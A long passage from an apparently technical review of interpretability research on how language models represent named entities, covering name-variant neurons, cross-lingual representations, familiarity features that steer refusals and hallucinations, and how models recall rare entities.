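Yona and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that several names can lead to one representation. They repeated their search for the top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B with altered names, and most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in layer 2. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did versions of "Paris" written in different scripts. They conclude that these neurons represent the entity rather than a string of tokens.

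The evidence covers one entity for each kind of change, and its strength varies. A misspelling such as "Barak Obama" leaves the last word intact, and the search reads the activation at the last token, so it could select the same neuron just because that neuron responds to "Obama". The results for Paris are harder to explain this way, because versions in different scripts share few or no tokens. However, a neuron for the meaning of a single word could still produce them, even if it doesn't distinguish the city from other things with "Paris" in their names.

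The pairs of names that share a neuron in the published list support that reading. Japan and the Empire of Japan are the weakest evidence, since the empire is an earlier form of the same state. Troy and Helen of Troy are stronger evidence. Suppressing their shared neuron hurt the model's recall about the city, but Helen's entry failed the same test, as one would expect from a neuron for the word "Troy". Conversely, "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" concern the same figure but have different neurons, and the two phrases end in different words.

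A neuron for the last word or its meaning can't explain the FBI result, because "Investigation" alone doesn't mean the FBI. The model must have combined the words of the full name before the neuron responded. Qwen2.5-7B probably has some neurons for entities and some for words, and the FBI is the only published example in which responses to different names clearly favor an entity neuron over a word neuron.

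Outside the Qwen family, searches with altered names found the same neuron as the original name 30 percent of the time in OLMo-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B, 40 percent in Mistral-7B and 50 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, with only ten attempts for each kind of change. These rates are far above chance for a search over hundreds of thousands of neurons, though shared last words may account for many of the matches. Llama had the highest rate, but few of its neurons could restore facts in the injection test, so finding the same neuron twice is weak evidence that the model uses it.

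Yona and colleagues repeated the search with the altered names, but not the interventions. Suppressing the neuron found with "FBI" and then asking about the Federal Bureau of Investigation would be a more convincing test. If the model still answered normally, the two names would have separate routes to the same facts.

### Names in other languages

Templeton and colleagues ran a similar check on the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, after deleting any English in parentheses. In every language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. They call this a basic check, and it covers only one landmark and one sentence per language. Those sentences also describe the bridge and its location, so the feature may not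 be responding to the name alone.

A feature that works in many languages fits a broader picture in which early layers turn words of any language into shared concepts and late layers turn those concepts back into words. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.2 1B, the SAE features active in 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers, while those specific to one language were mostly in the middle and late layers. Similarly, the representations of different English names for the same entity converge in early layers and separate again in later ones.

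Some work suggests that the shared stage is closer to English than to other languages. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Wendler and colleagues that converted activations at each layer into vocabulary tokens. The study found that when models trained mostly on English read other languages, their internal concepts were biased toward English. On this account, a model about to write the Chinese word for "flower" passes through a state close to the English word. Cárdenas Piepereit cites a 2025 study in which Dumas and colleagues patched activations between translation prompts and argued that a model's representation of a concept can be separated from the language of its output.

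Sakajo and colleagues measured the overlap between languages by averaging each sentence's activations and comparing translations with their English originals. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, the cosine similarity was close to 0.9 for all seven other languages, including Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar that the two models could hardly translate. This suggests that averages can be similar even when a model understands a language poorly, which weakens them as evidence for a shared space. When the researchers compared how the tokens within a sentence relate to one another, the languages with little training text differed much more from English than German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian did.

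None of these language studies except the Golden Gate check concerns named entities. Tests of factual answers are more relevant, because a model has to connect the foreign form of a name to what it has learned, often in English. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) asks the same multiple-choice questions about people, places, creative works and organizations in 12 languages. OLMo-2 7B answered 47 percent correctly in the nine languages with more training text and 38 percent in the other three, but it got only 1.7 percent of the facts right in every one of the 12 languages. For Qwen-2.5 7B, that share was 5.3 percent. Of the four training methods the paper compares, the best for consistency raised these shares to 6.4 and 11.8 percent.

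These shares are low, but they are far higher than they would be if Qwen's success in each language were independent of the others. In that case, it would get about 0.03 percent of the facts right in all 12 languages. Part of the excess must come from questions that are easy in every language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled repeated answers to open-ended questions from four models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Maverick, and found that the answers were also unstable across languages.

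A model may answer wrongly in Arabic because it failed to link the Arabic name to the entity, misread the question, or found the answer but could not express it in Arabic. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) separated some of these causes in *Fair Fact-Checking*. They asked eight models whether 1,500 claims in eight languages were true. Of the claims that a model judged correctly in English, it misjudged an average of 15.7 percent in another language.

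Each model's score is the chance that it rates a true claim above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic. But a linear probe on its activations for the Arabic claims scored 0.871, so the model had information about which claims were true that it failed to use.

The team suspected that the activations for Arabic hold the information in a different orientation. To test this, they ran the same claims through the model in both languages and fitted a correction for the activation $h$:

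$$h \leftarrow (h - \mu_{\text{ar}})\,R + \mu_{\text{en}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{ar}}$ and $\mu_{\text{en}}$ are the average activations for the Arabic and English claims, and $R$ is the rotation that best aligns the Arabic activations with the English ones. A rotation neither adds nor removes information, so any improvement must come from putting existing information where later layers can use it. The correction, applied at three layers at most, raised Llama-3B's score on new Arabic claims from 0.523 to 0.841. Averaged over models and languages, it closed 75 percent of the gap with English.

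The two languages did not strictly share a representation in Llama-3B, though a simple rotation could turn one into something close to the other. A probe or steering direction that an auditor built from English text might therefore miss the same content in Arabic. The experiment measured the truth of whole claims at the point where the model answers, so names could behave differently. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that concerns names. It linked a model's consistency to how well it aligns entities across languages, and found that using the subject's English name in the question made answers more consistent.

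### When a place stands for something else

A city's name can stand for a government, as in "Washington said it would respond", and a building's name can stand for the people who work there, as in "the White House denied the report". Linguists call this metonymy, and it is common. Zhang (2015), in *Exploring Metaphorical Senses and Word Representations for Identifying Metonyms*, cites a count in which 17 percent of place names in a set of German newspapers were metonymic.

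Most research on metonymy treats it as classification, where a program decides whether a name is used literally. *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (2024), a survey, notes that this work often covers only locations or organizations. Some of the best results came from training the language model BERT with the place name hidden, so that it had to rely on the rest of the sentence. *Target Word Masking for Location Metonymy Resolution* (2020) reviews 150 errors and disputes some of the official labels, including one that marks "England" as metonymic where, according to the paper, it means the country itself.

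More recent datasets, such as *ConMeC* (2025), have moved toward common nouns. There is less evidence about large language models. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) gives an example in which a model took a sentence about Australia beating Canada at soccer to mean that the country, not its team, had won. This is only one sentence tested on an old model, and it shows nothing about the model's activations.

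There seems to be no direct evidence from inside a model, as no study in this literature compares the activation at "Washington" in "Washington said" with the activations for the city, the president or "the US government". Sakata and colleagues' result for ambiguous names comes closest, since "Oxford" for the university is a borderline case of metonymy. But their scores combine such cases with unrelated namesakes, such as the town in Mississippi. Yona and colleagues' neuron for the White House is not direct evidence either, because the prompts used to search for it, such as "The origin of the White House", do not separate the building from the administration.

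Metonymy is also harder to study than ambiguity in general, because the clue often comes after the name. In a sentence that begins "Washington said", the model processes "Washington" before "said". Unless earlier text settles the meaning, the activation at the name cannot show which meaning applies, and the model has to resolve it at a later token. The usual method of reading the activation at the name's last token would miss this. Feeding in the sentence twice, as Sakata and colleagues did, would avoid this problem, but it shows what a model can infer from the full sentence, not what it does on a normal first pass.

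## How a model registers that a name is familiar

Pythia-12B failed to connect the pseudonym Jack Back with David Guetta and called Jack Back an actor, when it could have answered that it didn't know the name. A model can do that reliably only if its activations differ between names it has learned about and names it hasn't, and several studies have found such a difference. The difference is much the same for a basketball player, a film and a city, so it doesn't depend on any particular fact.

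### One pair of features for four kinds of entity

The most detailed evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete statements about each one. The statements covered birthplace, birth date and teams for players, and country, population, elevation and coordinates for cities.

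The team labeled an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded entities with exactly one correct attribute. They acknowledge that some labels are wrong, since a model can correctly guess an attribute of a city it has learned nothing about, or have learned a lot about a film but fail on the attributes tested.

They then recorded the activation at the last token of each name and passed it through Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs that covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models. For feature $j$ in layer $l$ and entity type $t$, they computed a separation score

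$$s^{\text{known},t}_{l,j} = f^{\text{known},t}_{l,j} - f^{\text{unknown},t}_{l,j}$$

where the two $f$ terms are the shares of known and unknown entities on which the feature is active. A score of 1 means that the feature is active on every known entity and on no unknown one. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown entities. Each feature's overall score is its lowest across the four types, and the team picked the feature with the highest overall score:

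$$\text{known-entity feature} = \arg\max_{l,j}\ \min_t\ s^{\text{known},t}_{l,j}$$

A feature that scores 0.9 for players but 0.1 for songs ranks below one that scores 0.5 for all four types. The team also excluded any feature active on more than 2 percent of random tokens from ordinary text.

In Gemma 2 2B, the features that best separate known from unknown names improved through the early layers and leveled off around layer 9. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), which audits the two best features overall, lists the known-entity feature in layer 13 and the unknown-entity feature in layer 15.

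The two features can distinguish names that look almost identical. In Gemma, the known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, Yona and colleagues found the same neuron for most misspellings of Barack Obama.

On the entities used to select them, the features were active almost exclusively on one class. Ferrando and colleagues also checked 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which the models should not know:

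| Share of the songs on which the feature was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The results go in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown-entity feature in Gemma missed nearly half of the songs. The team notes that some of the titles may appear in the training text. Even so, an auditor could not rely on one of these features to decide whether a model knows a particular name.

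The features also worked on sentences about companies such as Walmart, scientists such as Isaac Newton, and invented places, but this was shown only through examples and was not measured. The four types used to select the features include no politicians, governments or organizations.

### Turning refusals up and down

The Gemma 2 models come in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a chat version, which learned in further training to decline some questions it can't answer. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on the base version. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the same features control refusals in the chat version. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and added a feature's direction to the activations at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation itself.

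Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, for all four types of entity. The model also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers. The model normally refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but made up an answer when this direction was added.

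The team also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights. If $d$ is the direction, as a row vector of length 1, the edit to each matrix that writes to the residual stream is

$$W \leftarrow W - W d^\top d$$

so no layer can write anything along $d$. Refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than the steering that the chat model ordinarily relies on the direction, because it takes something away and doesn't push the activations far outside their usual range. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training put an existing signal to a new use.

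Strong steering can produce misleading results. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B incorrectly answered Berlin without steering. At strengths of 200 to 400 along the unknown-entity direction, it responded that it had no information. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and from 800 on it mostly changed his name to Leo Barnhart. The refusal counts come from strengths between 400 and 550.

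The effects were weaker in the other two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-entity direction raised refusals and deleting it lowered them, but the known-entity direction did not reduce them.

### The effect on the heads that extract facts

Models learn to refuse in chat training, but the features also affect how base models recall facts. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found that attention heads in later layers read attributes from the last token of the name, as Geva and colleagues had described in older models. Two such heads promoted words like "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "reggae" and "Jamaica" for the song "Boombastic".

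Both heads attended more to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity direction at a known name reduced the heads' attention to that name, and steering with the known-entity direction at an unknown name increased it. So the features help regulate how much information passes from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

To check whether the effect was specific to these features, the team compared them with ten random SAE features on 100 prompts. The known-entity feature raised average attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-ranked unknown-entity feature had a larger effect than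 nine of the ten, so the choice of a single best feature is somewhat arbitrary.

### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and traced how they connect, using the same approximate copy of the model as for the question about Dallas. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and replied that it could not find a record of him. When a user asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

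Their account of the difference has four steps:

1. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. These push toward an apology whatever the question is.
2. The tokens of a name, together with a general feature for first names, activate features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, and these inhibit the "can't answer" group.
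4. Meanwhile, features for sports promote the names of sports. They determine the answer only if the push toward an apology is weak enough.

For Batkin, the third step doesn't happen, so Haiku apologizes. On this account, Haiku declines unless something about the name stops it, so it doesn't need to detect that Batkin is unknown. Ferrando and colleagues did not test whether the unknown-entity feature in Gemma is also on by default.

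The team tested the account by intervening in Haiku. When they turned on the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Turning on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work were much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their evidence comes from a handful of prompts.

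### A familiar name and a missing fact

If familiarity with a name suppresses the refusal, the model should tend to make things up when it recognizes the name but lacks the fact. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Haiku. When they asked it to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it answered that it could not confidently name one.

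Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were weakly active in the question about Karpathy, but none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Suppressing the features that were active for Karpathy strengthened the "can't answer" features until the model refused. The suppressed features apparently responded to Karpathy's name, although the question was about a paper.

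Cheang, Chan and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, 2025) studied the same problem on a larger scale, with 12,293 factual questions. They divided the wrong answers of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B into two groups by blocking attention from the prompt's last token to the name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers, they counted the mistake as drawn from the model's associations with the name, such as answering that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that many texts mention alongside him. If the predictions changed less, they counted the answer as having little to do with the name.

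In LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 of the 8,787 wrong answers belonged to the first group. They were much more common for entities whose Wikipedia pages get many views:

| Answer by LLaMA-3-8B | Least popular entities | Most popular entities |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, drawn from associations with the name | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, unrelated to the name | 94% | 34% |

Inside the model, mistakes drawn from the name look like correct answers. Their activations at the name were about as long as those for correct answers, while the activations for unrelated mistakes were up to 5 percent shorter in the middle layers. Standard methods of detecting wrong answers scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unrelated mistakes but 0.48 to 0.69 on mistakes drawn from the name, where 0.5 is guessing. Training the model to refuse worked for 82 percent of the unrelated mistakes and 33 percent of those drawn from the name.

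Some of this similarity follows from the definition, because the team selected the first group by how strongly the answer depends on the name. But they point out that corrupting the activations at the name and at the end of the prompt also had similar effects on these mistakes and on correct answers, and the labeling did not use those activations.

Familiarity alone can't reveal such mistakes, since "Chicago" is as familiar as "Honolulu". *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) therefore labels each entity in a model's own answer as supported or hallucinated. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal more closely tied to correctness in an older chat model, Gemma 2B, just before the answer begins. The best feature they found was active on ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It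 separated right from wrong answers with a score of only 0.73.

### Plausible string, frequent name or known facts

Ferrando and colleagues' choice of entities leaves open what the signal measures. If a model can recall a player's team and birthplace, it has also seen the player's name often, and the name looks natural to it. The signal could reflect any of these three things. Discarding the entities that were neither clearly known nor clearly unknown to the model removed many of the cases that could have separated them.

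Ferrando and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that the features respond to predictable text. The last token of an obscure name is harder to predict than "Jordan" after "Michael". The team correlated each feature's activation with the probability the model had given to the token. The correlations in the three models were between 0.00 and 0.07, which the team calls negligible.

The known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B may merely track how predictable tokens are, and its weak correlation with predictability, 0.067, does not rule this out. The feature is active on only 0.6 percent of tokens. If a feature that rare were simply on or off, the correlation would be only about 0.08 even if the tokens it marks were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest. The evidence against this explanation is stronger for the unknown-entity features, because the explanation requires a clearly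 negative correlation and none of the three had one. A sharper test would compare names that are equally predictable but differ in fame.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, addressed plausibility by using three groups of names in each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians): 42 famous Polish names, 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented ones that follow the rules of Polish. Brzezinka read the activations of four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models, at the end of a question such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski?", before the model began to answer.

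A linear probe separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, with scores of 0.99 to 1.00. It separated famous athletes from obscure real ones equally well, so it doesn't simply detect made-up strings. It also separated obscure real athletes from invented ones, with scores of 0.82 to 0.91, although the models should know almost nothing about either group. Either some of the signal reflects how natural the name looks, or the models retain a little information about the obscure athletes.

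A later and larger study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), roughly limits how much of the probes' success spelling alone could explain. A classifier that saw only the letters of a name scored 0.79 at telling 1,200 real entities from 240 invented ones, while probes on the activations of four models scored 0.86 to 0.93.

The same study tested whether the probe's score rises with an entity's frequency, using views of its Polish Wikipedia page as a proxy. In Bielik 11B, the score rose steadily with page views, with a correlation of 0.57. In Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 14B, which had no special training on Polish, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.11. Developers made two PLLuM models by training existing models further on Polish text. With this training, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other.

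More exposure to Polish text therefore makes the signal follow popularity more closely. But exposure also teaches a model facts, so this result doesn't show whether the signal depends on how often the model has seen a name or on what it knows about the name. Brzezinka also trained the probes to distinguish the most popular names from invented ones, which by itself ties their scores to popularity.

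The first Bielik study gives the clearest evidence that a model can register a name as familiar without describing the person correctly. A probe on the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, distinguished famous from invented athletes with a score of 0.99. Yet under a strict judge, that model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, while the 11-billion-parameter model did so for 19. Under a more lenient judge, the numbers were 6 and 33. The small models often identified the person but added false achievements, such as a world championship for Lewandowski.

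The signal most likely reflects how much the model has absorbed about an entity overall, which makes it a poor guide to whether the model has any single fact right. It isn't only a measure of popularity, because in Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B it helped to predict wrong answers even after Brzezinka accounted for page views and entity type.

### What carries over to other models

Brzezinka's second study repeated the steering in Gemma 4 12B with a direction that didn't come from an SAE, so doubts about SAE features don't apply to the result. Brzezinka took the average activation at layer 30 for famous athletes, subtracted the average for obscure and invented ones, and added the resulting direction at every token with varying strength. The table shows how often the model refused to say who the athlete was.

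| Athletes | Unsteered | Toward familiar | Toward unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | |

When pushed toward "familiar", the model fluently invented biographies. Random directions of the same length garbled the output and never produced a refusal. Because the push applied to every token, the experiment shows that the direction can change the output, but not that Gemma uses it at the name without intervention. The experiment also covers only 42 athletes per group, the same ones Brzezinka used to compute the direction.

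Of the four models tested for refusals, only Gemma 4 12B ever refused. The Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models gave no refusals in 1,600 answers each, although probes could tell real from invented names in all three. Gemma refused 52 to 64 percent of the time when asked about real athletes, writers and musicians, but 3 percent of the time when asked about cities. Whether a model refuses therefore depends on what its developer trained it to do with the familiarity signal, and a confident answer doesn't show that the model recognizes the name.

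Within a model, the familiarity signal carries over well from one kind of entity to another. Brzezinka trained probes on one domain in the Bielik models and tested them on another, and their scores averaged 0.92 to 0.99. The large drops all involved cities, mainly because the questions about cities began with "What is" instead of "Who is". When the wording was the same for cities and writers, probes trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities, while probes trained on cities scored 0.82 to 0.98 on writers.

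Probes also worked when Brzezinka changed the question from Polish to English but kept the name the same. For names outside the training set, they retained 98 to 100 percent of their accuracy in Bielik and 74 to 93 percent in two Gemma 4 models.

Nobody in these studies applied a feature or probe from one model to another. Ferrando and colleagues searched for new features in Llama, and Brzezinka trained a new probe for each model. Brzezinka warns that similar results in different models don't establish a shared representation. An auditor would have to find the signal again in each model.

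### What the signal leaves out

A familiarity feature indicates that the model recognizes a name, while an entity cell represents a particular entity. When Yona and colleagues activated the Obama neuron at a meaningless "X", Qwen could answer questions about Obama. When Lindsey and colleagues turned on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, Haiku answered, but with a random sport. These features are the same for Michael Jordan as for anyone else the model recognizes, so they allow an answer without determining what it is. Jordan's identity has to come from the Jordan features that activate them.

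Known-entity features don't indicate whether the model's output favors the person named. The experiments in this section didn't measure approval, and the known-entity feature should be just as active for a hated dictator as for a beloved singer if both are equally famous. But familiarity can easily look like special treatment, since a model attends more to a president's name than to an unknown mayor's and is more willing to answer questions about the president. An auditor checking for favoritism should therefore compare the president with equally famous people.

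## What a model holds about rare entities

Most of the entities in the experiments so far are famous. An auditor may care about a junior minister or a regional newspaper that appears in only a few hundred training documents. A model may hold very little information about such an entity, or may hold information in a form that the usual tools don't detect.

### Popularity and accuracy

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents from which a model could have learned the answer to a question. For the question of where Dante was born, these were the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a model from 2022, answered 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both the entity in the question and the one in the answer, and more than 55 percent when about 10,000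 did.

Counts of documents that mention both the entity in a question and its answer are rough, since a hand check of 300 documents found that only about 60 percent held relevant information. They still predicted accuracy better than counts of either entity alone. When the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of one entity alone no longer predicted accuracy. A model seems to learn a fact from texts that connect the person with the answer, and a person's fame seems to help mainly because it brings more of those texts.

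People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect directly by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. The second time, they deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30 percent of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model could hardly answer them either.

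Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views, which are easier to obtain. On the 4,000 least popular of their 14,000 questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15 and 16 percent right, and GPT-3 got 19 percent. Over all the questions, GPT-3 got 35 percent and the 20-billion-parameter model 25 percent, so size helped mainly with popular entities. Kandpal and colleagues did find that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily as models grew, but they extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people.

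*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys several proposed reasons why models lose rare facts. A rare fact has few chances to change the weights during training, other text can interfere with it, and the tokenizer may break a rare name into fragments.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

Models from 2025 and 2026 have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that researchers have tested, but they recall the rare ones less reliably. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They gave each model the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it either continue the text or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model produced it at least once. They counted it as recalled without this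 help only if the model correctly answered four questions, two with the club as the answer and two with the band.

The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro. The lower two rows include only facts that the model had stored.

| | Least popular fifth of articles | Most popular fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning first | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with reasoning first | 83.4% | 95.9% |

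Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main problem for the best models is now recall, not storage. But the two standards exaggerate the contrast between storage and recall. Suppose a model passed any single test 95 percent of the time for popular entities and 90 percent of the time for rare ones, independently of the other tests. It would pass at least one of two storage tests 99.8 percent of the time for popular entities and 99 percent for rare ones, but it would pass all four recall tests only 81 and 66 percent of the time. The same five-point difference in reliability would look like almost no gap in storage and a large gap in recall.

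The effect of reasoning is better evidence that the storage tests measure something real. Reasoning let models built to reason before answering recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5 to 20 percent of the facts they had not stored.

Facts from Wikipedia are still fairly well known. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested more obscure facts with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The hardest tiers include questions about computer scientists with few citations, for which a model had to name both the researcher's field and something verifiable, such as a paper or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not do this reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

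Across 93 open models, accuracy on these questions rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters ($R^2$ = 0.91), and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li's explanation is that a model cannot infer when an obscure museum opened from anything else it knows. Picking one year out of about 500 takes about 9 bits of information, and published estimates put a model's capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so storing each such date takes roughly two to five parameters.

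A model may also hold only part of what its training text contains about an entity. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 facts on which web pages disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910, using pages from text that developers normally filter out of training data. The three strongest of 32 models gave a wrong answer or none on only 2 to 3 percent of the questions, but the best of them gave both versions only 52 percent of the time. Models gave both more often when more documents supported the less common version. These are often little-known facts about well-known people, so the low failure rate is weaker evidence about obscure people.

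Open-ended questions produce even lower figures. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models for everything they knew about random Wikipedia subjects, most of which are not famous. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, covered 26 percent of the statements in a reference collection, and no model covered more than 35 percent. A model may know more than it states, so these figures are a lower limit on its knowledge.

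### Frequency and linear directions

Frequency also affects how a model represents a fact. Merullo and colleagues asked whether linear relational embeddings, which approximate how a model gets from a subject to the answer, work better for relations that appear more often in the training text.

They counted how often the subject and object of a fact, such as John Lennon and the Beatles, occur in the same stretch of text. For two OLMo models, they reconstructed the training sequences, about 2 trillion tokens in all. For GPT-J, they counted within whole documents in its training data. They then fitted an LRE for each of about two dozen relations, and for OLMo they repeated this at eight points during training.

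Their main measure was causality, the success rate of edits made with the LRE. In the OLMo models, a relation's causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often its subjects and objects occurred together. The correlation was 0.66 with the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 with that of the objects, which fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding about accuracy. Above a certain average number of co-occurrences, causality was nearly always very high, at over 0.9 on average:

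| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

The stage of training made no difference. Relations that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens usually already had a good LRE. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish that.

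These thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so they don't apply directly to one person. The relation between countries and their capitals may pass the threshold because of often-mentioned countries like France and Japan, and the analysis doesn't show whether the same matrix works for a country that the training text rarely mentions. It also doesn't show that frequency causes linearity. Testing that would take a retraining experiment like the one by Kandpal and colleagues, but they measured accuracy, not the form of the representation.

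A model can recall rare facts without a good LRE. With five worked examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, although a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. The LRE's causality score for this relation was only 44 percent. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that confusing catalog names may explain some of the poor fit. An auditor who looked only for linear directions would underestimate what the model knows about stars.

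### Estimating frequency from the model

How often a term appears in a model's training data affects how the model represents it, so Merullo and colleagues tried to predict that frequency from the representations. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, using the LRE scores for a fact and the model's probability of giving the right answer. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

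The random forest correctly predicted the count for the object of a fact, such as the Beatles, about 70 percent of the time on relations it had not seen. The next table shows how well it worked when the researchers trained it on one model and tested it on the other. The predictions without LRE scores use only the model's probabilities and accuracy, and the last column shows the result of always predicting the average count.

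| Predicted count | Tested on | With LRE scores | Without LRE scores | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Object | OLMo | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Subject and object together | OLMo | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The method is useful for estimating how often objects occur, at least in GPT-J. It adds little for co-occurrences, because most of those counts are close to the average, so guessing the average already does well.

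Individual predictions can be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data. The random forest estimated 5,826 mentions from the fact that she is Prince William's mother, but 131 from the fact that she is Prince Harry's. For the constellation Boötes, it predicted almost a million mentions, when the true count was 2,817. An auditor could use the method to tell a household name from an obscure one in a model whose training data are secret, but not to detect that a developer had doubled the amount of text about one politician.

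### Why a dictionary may have no feature for an entity

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a limited number of features, and rare entities are the least likely to get one. Templeton and colleagues found this by checking which concepts had features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", had the model describe the five strongest features at the last token, and then judged by hand whether any description was mainly about Feynman. The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest SAE, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

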